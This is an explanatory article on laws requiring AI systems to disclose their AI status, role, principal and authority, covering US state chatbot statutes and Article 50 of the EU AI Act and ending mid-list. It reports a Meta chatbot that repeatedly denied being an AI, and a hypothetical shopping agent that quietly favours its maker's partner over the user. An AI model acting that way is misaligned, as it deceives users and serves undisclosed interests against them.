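# Laws requiring AI systems to disclose what capacity they act in

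## What an AI's capacity consists of

Businesses, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to talk to the people they serve, in writing and increasingly by voice. Because people can mistake these systems for humans, legislatures have passed laws to make sure they know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that such a duty has applied in the European Union since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the Union's general statute on AI. In the United States, individual states set the rules. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, a law firm's survey, finds that these state laws share a baseline requirement that a business disclose that its chatbot is not human if the chatbot could reasonably lead a user to believe otherwise.

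An AI's capacity is the standing in which it deals with someone. It consists of the fact that it is an AI, what job it does, whom it works for and what it has the power to decide. Someone who deals with a human representative usually knows, or can find out, the last three of these facts. They matter just as much when the representative is a machine.

An invented case helps to distinguish the parts of an AI's capacity. A woman calls her health insurer, Northgate Health, about the bill for a knee scan. An AI system answers in a warm voice, introduces itself as Sophie from Northgate Health, calls itself her care adviser and, after a few questions, says it can approve the claim. Northgate set the system up to handle claims calls, chose its name and voice, and runs it on a language model that another company trained.

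Sophie's capacity has four parts:

- AI status is the fact that the speaker is an AI system and not a human being.
- Role is the function the AI performs in the exchange, including any licensed profession it claims. Sophie handles claims, though "care adviser" suggests something closer to nursing.
- The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the AI acts, which for Sophie is Northgate.
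- Authority is the power to decide, promise or agree to something that binds the principal. In Sophie's case the question is whether its approval commits Northgate to pay for the scan.

Sophie can tell the caller the truth, something false or nothing on each of these four points, which makes eighty-one possible combinations. A law that ensures a true statement of AI status still leaves twenty-seven, and the caller hears the truth about all four points in only one of them.

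Even if Sophie opens the call by saying that it is an AI, the caller may take "care adviser" to mean that it is weighing her medical needs, when it only checks her claim against the insurer's rules. She may also take "your care adviser" to mean that it is on her side. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a similar risk with shopping software. A user asks for an item costing less than $500. The software finds it at $425 and $450, and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the software has a deal with that seller. The user has stayed within budget and has no way of knowing that anything went wrong. Northgate's caller would be in the same position if Sophie left out a more generous way of filing her claim. She may also misunderstand "I can approve that", which could mean that the system releases the payment or that it sends a recommendation to a human reviewer,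 who may refuse it.

Conversely, Sophie could let the caller believe it is a human clerk while accurately describing its job, employer and powers. The caller would then understand everything that affects her money, despite mistaking Sophie for a human.

Listeners, however, infer some of the four parts from others. Riedl and Desai give the example of a business card with the title "VP of Operations", from which an outsider may infer that the holder has the power to sign large contracts. Similarly, if an AI claims to be a nurse, listeners may infer that it is human, since people expect nurses to be human. One false statement can therefore create several false beliefs, which a single correction may not remove.

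### Operator, model developer and persona

Northgate is Sophie's operator, meaning the business that offers the AI system to the public, whether or not it built the underlying model. The model developer is the company that trained the model. "Sophie" is a persona, meaning the name, voice, appearance and character that an operator gives an AI system.

An operator usually creates a persona with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages and that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai point out that these instructions generally take priority over the user's. They cite a 2025 specification in which OpenAI ranked the sources of instruction for its own models, with the platform first, the application's developer second and the user third. In one of OpenAI's examples, a seller's assistant is asked about a competitor's product, declines,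 and offers to describe the seller's similar products.

The same model can be Sophie at Northgate and, at the same time, a hotel's booking clerk or a bank's debt collector. Its role, principal and authority depend on each operator's arrangements, but it is an AI in every case. A model developer could train a model to admit to being an AI in every setting, but could not train it to know that Sophie may approve scans up to a certain price, because only Northgate has that information.

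Statutes use these words differently, especially "operator". Under the AI Act, an operator is any provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this an overarching category, which allows the Act to set some rules for everyone in the chain and others for particular members. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Northgate could well be both, since it put its name to Sophie and uses Sophie for its business. The model developer would be the provider of the model.

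American statutes use their own terms for the party they regulate. California's companion chatbot law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the law's definition of an "operator" as a person who makes a platform for such chatbots available to a user in the state. Utah's statute puts its general duty on a "supplier", and Maine's applies to any "person". Lawyers often write "deployer" for all of them. So a company can be an operator under one law and not under another without changing what it does.

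"Capacity" also has a second legal meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from an influential summary of American law, uses it to mean the legal ability to act as a principal or an agent at all.

### Principals, agents and legal persons

"Agent" causes more confusion than any of these. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that in computer science, an agent is software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of an objective. The legal meaning is narrower and concerns a relationship between persons. Under the American Law Institute's definition, agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A human claims clerk at Northgate is an agent in this sense. If the clerk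 approves a claim with authority to do so, Northgate, not the clerk, owes the money.

On the prevailing view, Sophie cannot take the clerk's place in that relationship because an AI system is not a legal person. Legal persons, chiefly human beings and companies, can hold rights and owe duties in their own name. Sophie cannot own anything, and the caller cannot sue it. Kolt (2026) quotes the Restatement's commentary, under which computer programs can be neither principals nor agents and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The commentary limits this to "at present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for a different rule as the technology advances. Some scholars already argue for a different rule, under which a business that uses a computer as it would use a human agent would face the same legal treatment. Others reply that agency law would only complicate matters, since it presumes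 that the software itself bears some responsibility.

American legislatures that have considered AI personhood have so far rejected it. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) traces the first such statute to Idaho, which in 2022 denied personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four states with bans: Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee.

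Northgate is thus Sophie's principal in the everyday sense that Sophie speaks and acts for it, but in strict law Sophie is closer to a tool through which Northgate acts for itself. Any legal duty concerning what Sophie tells callers has to fall on a company or a human being. Under Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection statutes cannot defend itself on the ground that the AI made the statement. Placing the duty on a company or a human being also has a practical basis, since Riedl and Desai observe that human agents behave partly because they can face financial and even criminal penalties, and software cannot.

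### Volunteering, answering and not lying

Legislators have used three techniques to inform people of a fact about an AI system, or at least to keep them from being wrong about it. The techniques differ mainly in how the law treats silence about that fact.

Under a duty to volunteer information, staying silent is a breach. The EU's rule on AI status is the clearest model. People must learn that they are dealing with an AI from the start of the first interaction, unless this is obvious, and the European Commission wants that exception read narrowly. Sophie would have to identify itself as an AI when it answered the phone. Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) is softer and requires notice only where a reasonable consumer could otherwise take the machine for a human. Sophie would probably be covered, because it has a woman's name and a natural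 voice. The drawback of volunteering is that every caller has to sit through the notice, including those who already know or do not care, and each further fact the law requires makes the notice longer.

A duty to answer truthfully applies only when the listener asks. In ordinary consumer dealings, the Utah Legislature requires a business to reveal that it is using AI if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request". "Am I talking to a real person?" would surely count, but a remark that the voice sounds tired would not. This kind of rule places almost no burden on businesses and informs the people who want to know. However, it protects only people who already suspect they are talking to an AI, and fewer will suspect it as the voices sound more human.

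A ban on false claims lets the business stay silent so long as it does not mislead. California applies such a ban to role. *CA AB489* (California Legislature) prohibits wording, in an AI system's advertising or functioning, that implies that a licensed human health professional is providing the care or advice. New York has recently applied a ban to AI status. *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed bills in October 2026 to ban chatbots from posing as humans. Bans are harder to apply to implied claims. Sophie never claims to be a nurse, but a regulator and Northgate could argue for a long time about whether "care adviser" comes too close to such a claim.

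Some statutes combine a ban on deception with an incentive to disclose. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, for the purpose of deceiving that person in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot is exempt from liability, so in practice a cautious business will disclose it. Utah gives businesses a similar incentive by shielding those whose AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the conversation.

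These techniques could apply to an AI's capacity as well as to its AI status. A law could require Sophie to announce that it acts for the insurer, to answer truthfully when a caller asks whether a human has to confirm the approval, or to refrain from overstating its powers. Legislators have shown little interest in such rules. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research organisation, sorts American chatbot legislation into six groups. Duties to tell users that they are not talking to a human fall under transparency, and limits on posing as a licensed professional fall under professional licensure. The other groups cover minors' access, harmful content, data protection and enforcement. None of the six is about whom a chatbot acts for or what it may decide.

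Older and more general law governs those two matters, and most of it dates from a time when every representative was human.

| Part of capacity | The caller's question about Sophie | Law that mainly governs it |
|---|---|---|
| AI status | Is this a human being or an AI? | American bot-disclosure and chatbot statutes; Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
| Role | Is this a claims handler or someone qualified to advise on care? | Title protection, meaning rules that reserve words such as "doctor" for licence holders, and professional licensing |
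| Principal | Does it act for Northgate or for me? | The law of agency; impersonation rules where the AI falsely claims to speak for someone |
| Authority | If it approves my claim, must Northgate pay? | The law of agency, chiefly apparent authority: authority that an outsider reasonably believes in because of what the principal said or did |

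## American laws that make AI systems say they are AI

American state laws on disclosing AI status vary widely. California's oldest statute on the subject forbids only deliberate deception about AI status to influence a sale or a vote. A Washington statute that takes effect in January 2027 requires a notice at the start of every conversation and another at least every three hours. The strictest laws cover companion chatbots, and nearly all of them exempt customer service. An AI that handles insurance claims, such as Sophie, therefore falls mainly under the milder laws.

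### California's bot law of 2018

Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), a law firm's client note, describes California's SB 1001 as the first regulation of its kind in the country. Legislators were thinking more about social media than customer service. ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, quotes a Senate analysis of the bill that dwelt on the 2016 election, when Russian agents published more than 131,000 messages on Twitter and reached 126 million users on Facebook.

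The original bill was much broader than the final law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), the March 2018 version would have covered anyone who used a bot online intending to mislead people, without disclosing it, whatever the purpose. It would also have required online platforms to let users report such bots, respond to the reports quickly and send regular figures to the state's Attorney General. The legislature dropped the platforms' duties and narrowed the offence. The final text still defines an "online platform" as a site with at least ten million monthly American visitors, but uses the term only to say that the law places no duty on the platforms' service providers.

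A breach of the enacted statute, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), has to contain every one of these elements:

- Someone uses a bot, meaning an automated online account whose posts or actions are all, or nearly all, not the result of a person.
- The bot communicates with a person in California online, which means on a public-facing website, web application or digital application.
- The user of the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
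- The purpose is to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
- The deception serves to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

The offence is hard to prove because it requires deception about the content of the conversation. Suppose a shop gives its sales bot a human name and lets customers think that a person is typing. The shop has misled them about the bot's identity, but if everything the bot tells them about the goods is true, the shop can argue that it deceived nobody about content. A prosecutor might reply that the false human identity is part of the content. But that reading would make the separate content requirement redundant, and courts usually avoid readings with that effect.

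The law does not cover Sophie. Sophie works by telephone, and a phone call is hard to fit into the definition of "online". Northgate is also not selling the caller anything, because she has already had her scan. Even if Northgate moved Sophie to a chat window on its website and had it say it was human, the law would not cover the claims conversation unless Northgate used the lie to sell something, such as a more expensive policy. Northgate could then avoid liability with a clear and conspicuous statement that Sophie is a bot.

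The statute contains no penalty of its own. Perkins Coie notes that it gives individuals no right to sue, and says a business could owe up to $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

### AB 410, the attempt to widen it

The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), introduced in February 2025 as AB 410, would have turned this narrow prohibition into a general duty. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered later questions about its identity truthfully and did not try to mislead people about it. These duties would have applied regardless of intent and whether or not a sale or an election was involved. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games, and it set a penalty of $1,000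 per violation.

The duty to answer truthfully responded to the problem of chatbots that are labelled as AI but deny it when asked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) cites tests by the magazine *WIRED* of Meta's celebrity chatbots, which carried the label "AI by Meta" under the character's picture. When *WIRED* asked a character modelled on the chef Roy Choi whether it was an AI, it answered that it was "the real deal" and kept denying it when asked again. Meta replied that it labels its AIs at the start of a conversation. A law that required only a notice would have allowed these denials, even though they contradicted the label in the same window.

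Preventing such denials is harder than giving a notice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) points out that a developer can program the opening disclosure before the bot receives any human input, or display a banner. To stop a bot from ever claiming to be human, the developer has to test it against people who try to make it lie. The committee thought this was manageable because researchers had found ways to automate much of the testing.

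The bill also raised a constitutional question that applies to every law in this section. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring all chatbots to disclose that they are bots, not just deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It reasoned that many chatbots deliver what people have written or coded, so the requirement forces those people to include a notice in their own speech.

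The Assembly committee found this argument persuasive for scripted programs but doubtful for generative AI, because programmers do not choose its words. It relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI's output becomes less connected to human choices. It also noted that courts review disclosure duties less strictly than limits on speech, and that AB 410 did not restrict what a bot could talk about. The committee conceded that some bots may follow a person's message so closely that the duty to disclose would burden that person's speech.

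For a business assistant, the point about disclosure duties is the better defence. Northgate decides much of what Sophie tells callers, so Sophie's statements are fairly closely linked to human choices. But a short factual notice leaves Northgate free to tell callers whatever else it wants.

The California Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2, Microsoft supported it, and the state Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no opponents when it considered the bill in July. But on 29 August 2025 a committee held the bill under submission, which keeps a bill from reaching a vote, so it did not amend the 2018 law.

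### Utah and Maine

Utah's duty to disclose AI when a customer clearly asks covers only generative AI. The Utah Legislature defines this as a system that learns from data, simulates human conversation and produces unscripted output with limited or no human oversight, so a phone menu that plays recorded answers is not covered. The conversation must also be connected to a consumer transaction, a term the statute takes from Utah's general consumer sales law. Northgate might argue that a dispute over an existing insurance claim is not a consumer transaction.

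Utah also has a safe harbour, which protects businesses whose AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the conversation. The AI can state that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant. A permanent label in a chat window meets the "throughout" condition. On the telephone, Sophie would presumably have to repeat the disclosure. The statute does not specify how often, though the state's Division of Consumer Protection may make rules on the acceptable forms of disclosure. The safe harbour covers only the disclosure rule. If Sophie announced that it was an AI but misdescribed the caller's insurance cover, Northgate would still be liable for the false description under Utah's other consumer laws.

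The division can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation. If the division takes the business to court, the judge can also order the business to pay the money it received through the violation to the people it injured. Utah has a separate, stricter rule for licensed occupations, which belongs with the laws on professional claims.

Maine's law applies whether or not the customer asks if they are dealing with AI. According to Verrill's *Maine Law Now Requires Limited Disclosures of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Governor Janet Mills signed it on 12 June 2025. It took effect that September. The law forbids using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing that they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer receives a clear and conspicuous notice. In *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*,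 CompliancePoint interprets this broad wording as covering pre-recorded messages as well as AI.

Maine's test of what "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" closely resembles Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a draft that the consumer advocacy group wrote for state legislatures. The draft makes the practice unlawful whether or not any consumer was misled. Maine's wording has much the same effect because it concerns how the system comes across, not what a particular customer believed.

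Sophie's name and voice probably trigger the duty, but a text window headed "Northgate automated help", with a robot for an icon, might need no notice. When the duty applies could also change without any amendment to the law. If people come to expect a machine whenever they ring a large company, a reasonable consumer becomes harder to mislead and the duty applies in fewer cases, though more convincing voices would have the opposite effect.

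Maine's law does not specify when the notice must come or require that it be repeated. A caller might describe her medical history to Sophie for several minutes before hearing that no human is listening, and Northgate could still argue that it had complied.

### California's customer service law

AB 1609 comes closest to a law written for systems like Sophie. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text that California's governor signed on 28 September 2026. The law applies to any "large private business", defined as one that provides goods and services to customers and has more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It covers customers whose account address is in California. The law defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and that a business uses for service or support relating to the sale or delivery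 of goods or services.

The law never allows a large business to represent that its chatbot is a human. The business must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled into thinking otherwise. The disclosure must be clear and conspicuous, and in the medium the chatbot uses to deal with the customer. Northgate could not satisfy the law with a line on its website if Sophie speaks to people by telephone.

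The law also requires a large business to let customers ask for a human agent through ordinary commands, menus or spoken requests during its regular business hours. The business must then make a good faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

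CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), which tracks the bill's successive versions, shows that the disclosure rules at first covered any operator of a customer service chatbot available to someone in California. An early version would also have given large online businesses five minutes to provide a human and required them to set up a complaints process for failures to do so. The legislature later limited the whole law to large businesses, extended the deadline to 15 minutes and removed the complaints process.

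It also widened an exemption for hospitals to cover their communications about billing, insurance, prior authorisation and much else. The law has no equivalent exemption for insurers. If Northgate's revenue is large enough, and if handling a claim counts as delivering the insurance the customer paid for, Sophie would have to identify itself when discussing the bill for the knee scan. The hospital's billing bot would have no such duty under this law when discussing the same bill.

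Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The text sets no start date, so California's default of 1 January 2027 applies.

### Companion chatbot laws

The strictest requirements for chatbots to disclose that they are AI are in the companion chatbot laws of twelve states. These laws grew out of worries about emotional dependence, self-harm and children, and they regulate more than disclosure. They all place the duties on the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company trained the model.

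State laws differ in which AI systems they cover. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) finds the widest definitions in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which regulate any publicly accessible AI service that primarily simulates human conversation. California, Connecticut and Washington cover systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions, which probably includes many general-purpose assistants not sold as companions. Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island cover only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. Among other things, such a system must ask the user emotional questions without prompting, which many assistants never do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) draws the same contrast between the capability-based definitions in California and Washington and the behaviour-based one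 in Oregon.

All twelve laws require a notice of AI status, but seven require it only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. Colorado, Georgia, New York, Rhode Island and Washington require it regardless. A conditional rule avoids giving the notice to people who do not need it, such as users who have paid for an app advertised as an AI companion. It also lets the operator decide first whether its own product needs the notice, and a regulator who disagrees has to prove that the product would mislead people. Under an unconditional rule, the regulator only has to check whether the notice appeared.

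Six states also require operators to repeat the notice every three hours while an adult keeps using the chatbot. Connecticut lets operators keep a written notice visible throughout instead. Eichen and Leong find that every state with special protections for minors requires repeated notice to them even if it is obvious that the chatbot is an AI, and that Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington require it every hour.

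Washington and Connecticut require more than a notice that a chatbot is AI. The Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks. They must also prevent any other output that "refutes or conflicts with" the disclosure. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses almost the same words. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) singles out Washington for protecting users of every age in this way, but nothing in Connecticut's section limits it to minors either.

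Meta's chef would fail this test if it counted as a companion, because the label under its picture would no longer excuse its denials in the chat. Connecticut does not require a notice for a companion that is plainly artificial, but the operator must still stop it from claiming to be human.

Such a rule interferes with fiction. A user may ask a companion chatbot to play a human detective and never want it to break character. Eichen and Leong conclude that operators will need safeguards that hold even in role-play. The statutes require "reasonable measures", not perfect results, so an operator whose chatbot breaks the rule once in a long, elaborate role-play has some defence. New York has since taken a similar approach in bills against chatbots posing as humans, which its governor signed in October 2026.

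### How far the exemptions reach

Most of this does not affect Sophie. According to Tobey and colleagues, every companion law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots that businesses use for business purposes. Hawaii's definition would probably exclude Sophie anyway, because Northgate did not design Sophie to simulate a relationship.

The exemptions have limits, though. Connecticut's covers a chatbot that a business uses only for listed purposes, which include customer service and financial services, and does not market as a companion. In Washington, a customer service bot can lose its exemption if it keeps up a relationship over several conversations and produces output likely to stir the user's emotions. For example, a man might ring Northgate every week during his wife's cancer treatment. If Sophie remembers the earlier calls, asks how his wife is and consoles him when the news is bad, Northgate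 could lose the exemption and owe all the companion duties, starting with a notice at the beginning of each call.

The clause joins its two conditions with "and", so it seems to withdraw the exemption only from a bot that meets both. The neighbouring exemption for smart speakers joins the same conditions with "or", which suggests that the legislature chose the words deliberately. But Eichen and Leong, describing Georgia's and Washington's clauses together, write "and/or". A cautious insurer would assume that meeting either condition could be enough to lose the exemption.

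### Penalties and start dates

The total penalty under these laws depends heavily on how violations are counted. Georgia allows up to $10,000 for each knowing violation and counts each day and each affected user as a separate violation. An operator that knowingly left out the notice for 1,000 users over ten days would commit 10,000 violations and face a theoretical maximum of $100 million. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cap the total at $500,000 per operator.

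Accounts differ on Colorado's penalty. Eichen and Leong put it at $5,000 per violation, with each output counting as a separate violation. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group, puts it at $20,000 per violation under the state's Consumer Protection Act, with no cap.

| Law | When adults must receive notice of AI status | Main penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, bot law | Never, but disclosure removes liability | Up to $2,500 per violation, through the Unfair Competition Law | 1 July 2019 |
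| Utah | When they clearly ask | Up to $2,500 per violation | 7 May 2025 |
| Maine | If a reasonable consumer may be misled | Remedies of the Unfair Trade Practices Act | September 2025 |
| California, AB 1609 | If a reasonable person is likely to be misled | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| California, companion law | If a reasonable person would be misled | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
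| Colorado | Always, and every three hours | $5,000 (Eichen and Leong) or $20,000 (Healthier Colorado) per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | If a reasonable person would be misled; then every three hours or a permanent notice | Up to $5,000 per wilful violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | Always, and every three hours | $10,000 per knowing violation | 1 July 2027 |
| Hawaii | If a reasonable person would be misled | $500 to $10,000 per violation, counted daily | On signing; in force by September 2026 |
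| Idaho, Iowa | If a reasonable person would be misled | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; capped at $500,000 | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska | If a reasonable person would be misled | Actual damages plus at least $1,000 per violation; capped at $500,000 | 1 July 2027 |
| New York | Always, and every three hours | Up to $15,000 per day | 5 November 2025 |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person would be misled | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2027 |
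| Rhode Island | Always, and every three hours | Up to $15,000 per day | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | Always, and every three hours | Up to $7,500 per violation in suits by the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

Only California, Oregon and Washington let users sue under their AI companion laws. In Washington, users can seek an injunction, compensation for actual damage and their legal costs (Mayer Brown, 2026). In other states with such laws, users depend on the state's Attorney General to enforce them.

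### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could displace all of these statutes, because a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state one. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws, except for those on child safety.

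An executive order cannot repeal state statutes, and this one did not stop states from passing new ones. Connecticut's Senate passed its bill 32 to 4 in April 2026 and its House 131 to 17 in May, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. At the start of September, Tobey and colleagues counted three companion laws in force and nine due to take effect in 2027. Congress was still considering several proposals on AI and chatbots, so businesses have to prepare for the state laws.

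If Congress adopted an override with a child-safety exception, the hourly notices for minors would be the most likely to survive. The laws that matter most to Sophie, in Maine, Utah and California, protect consumers of every age, so they would be more likely to be overridden.

### What a compliant notice leaves out

To satisfy every state at once, Northgate could have Sophie open each call with "Hello, I'm Sophie, your AI care adviser. I'm an artificial intelligence, not a human." Sophie would repeat the second sentence during the call and never claim to be a person. That would meet Maine's test, qualify for Utah's safe harbour and comply with the disclosure rules in AB 1609. It would also meet Washington's requirements if Sophie became a companion there.

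The caller with the knee scan knows she has reached Northgate, but she still does not know what a "care adviser" does, and she cannot learn from the notice that hers applies the company's policy on costs. Several companion laws restrict a bot's claims to provide professional care, but they exempt most customer service bots and do not require any bot to describe its actual job.

The caller also does not learn from the disclosure what authority Sophie has. Even if "I can approve that" is false, it does not contradict the disclosure that Sophie is not human, so Washington's ban on contradictory output would not cover it. General consumer protection law, which these statutes leave in place, might cover it, but only as a deception after the event. No AI-status statute requires Northgate to tell the caller beforehand who decides.

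Unlike the other laws, AB 1609 lets her ask for a human instead of Sophie, and she should normally get one, or an appointment with one. The law defines that human as an employee, contractor or representative who provides customer service or support. It does not require the person to have any power over her claim, so she could wait 15 minutes for a clerk who can only forward the file to the same reviewer.

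AB 410 would have made no difference here, because it only required a truthful answer about whether the speaker was a bot or a human. An older California rule on automated calls, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among existing laws, requires more disclosure. Before a business plays a recorded message to someone it has called with an automatic dialling device, a live human voice must state the nature of the call and name the business. The caller must also ask for consent to play the message and disclose whether the voice in it is artificial. The rule does not protect Northgate's customers, because Sophie only answers calls.

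## The European Union's duty to reveal AI status

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The only exceptions are for obviously artificial interactions and for law enforcement. Unlike most American companion chatbot laws, the Act does not exempt customer service. The rule also covers systems that were on the market before it took effect on 2 August 2026.

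The article is short, and most of the detail comes from guidelines the European Commission published on 20 July 2026. The *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains their full text. According to the guidelines, the notice should help people make informed decisions about what a system tells them, avoid relying on it too heavily and judge how far to trust it.

### A duty to build the notice into the product

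Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, not on a deployer that only uses the system. Other paragraphs of Article 50 require deployers to label deep fakes and to tell people when a system is used to detect their emotions. If Northgate used software to detect anger in its callers' voices, it would have to tell them.

Suppose Northgate also sells health insurance in Ireland, and Sophie answers the telephone there. Northgate had the system developed and put it into service under its own name, so it is the provider. The answer is less clear for a business that rebrands another company's assistant. Northgate must have the notice working from Sophie's first call and for as long as Sophie is in service. Northgate could not avoid the duty by running Sophie from the United States. The Act also covers foreign providers whose systems' output people use in the Union, although the European Commission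 does not think incidental or unforeseeable use there should be enough on its own.

The company that trained Sophie's underlying model has no duty under Article 50(1) unless it also provides the system. The Commission still encourages model developers to include measures that help identify AI systems, because this makes compliance easier for the businesses that use their models.

The duty applies to open-source systems but not to systems that serve only scientific research. The Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell a talking AI from a human, which a notice would ruin. If the same system also answered customers, its provider would have to tell them they were talking to an AI.

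### Which conversations the duty covers

Under the guidelines, a system has to meet four conditions before Article 50(1) applies:

- It is an AI system. Traditional out-of-office emails and quick replies that follow fixed rules are not.
- Its provider intends it to interact, which means a two-way exchange. One question and one reply are enough, and the AI may speak first. A spam filter or a gate that recognises faces does not interact in this sense.
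- The interaction is direct. A person who receives AI output from another human being is not interacting directly with the AI.
- The interaction is with natural persons, meaning human beings. Exchanges between machines do not count if their output is not meant to reach anyone.

Sophie meets all four conditions. If a human clerk took the call and Sophie only suggested answers on the clerk's screen, Sophie would not be interacting directly with the caller, so no notice would be needed. Having a supervisor listen in would not remove the duty, because the European Commission warns that the mere possibility of human intervention is not enough. In a chat that mixes human and AI replies, Northgate must disclose which ones come from the AI, unless a human who is the customer's main contact has properly reviewed and sent them. This exemption is open to abuse because customers cannot tell how carefully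 a clerk reviewed a reply.

The second condition is controversial for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. The Act covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines cover agents that are "capable" of it. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, points out that this goes beyond the Act's literal text. The difference would matter for an agent that was built to fill in online forms but can also email a hotel and negotiate with the receptionist. If a provider cannot predict these interactions, the Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. The Commission also wants agents to disclose whom they act for, which Article 50 does not mention.

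### What counts as informing people

Article 50(5) requires the information to be "clear and distinguishable", to be given no later than the first interaction, and to meet the accessibility rules that apply to the service. The European Commission applies "first interaction" to each person separately and expects a notice at least once at the start of each session, so a returning caller would hear it again.

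The notice must state explicitly that the other party is artificial, not human. The EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content does not cover conversations. For those, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, providers decide on adequate measures themselves, taking the guidelines into account. For telephone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone may help but is not enough by itself.

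The guidelines also list forms of notice that are insufficient on their own. The examples in this table apply them to Sophie.

| Form of notice | Example | Why it is insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and conditions, web addresses or documentation | A clause in the policy booklet about AI on the telephone lines | The caller does not encounter it during the call |
| Machine-readable marking | An inaudible watermark in Sophie's voice | The caller cannot perceive it |
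| Ambiguous wording | "I'm Sophie, your assistant" | A human could say the same |
| General statement | "Northgate's services use AI" | It does not identify Sophie as an AI |
| Technical description | "This system uses LLMs" | It names a technology, large language models, without explaining what this means for the caller |

Many businesses call their chatbots "virtual assistants", and the guidelines do not specifically address that phrase. The phrase is risky because human secretaries who work remotely also use it, so "AI assistant" is much safer.

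The Commission objects to the word "assistant" because it can hide the fact that the user is dealing with a machine, not because it describes the job badly. "I'm Sophie, your AI care adviser" would probably pass, although the caller could still think that Sophie was assessing her medical needs. The guidelines come closer to requiring disclosure of role when they criticise technical descriptions for not explaining the system's "function or implications", but their passage on what a notice must contain mentions only the artificial nature of the other party. Article 50 would give a regulator little basis for requiring Sophie to explain its job.

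### When one notice is not enough

One prominent notice before the conversation will usually be enough. The European Commission wants providers to keep notices proportionate, partly because people stop noticing warnings that they see all the time. In riskier settings, however, it considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary. These include:

- conversations with children, elderly people, people with disabilities or people with low literacy;
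- long exchanges in which users may be distressed or at risk of something like addiction;
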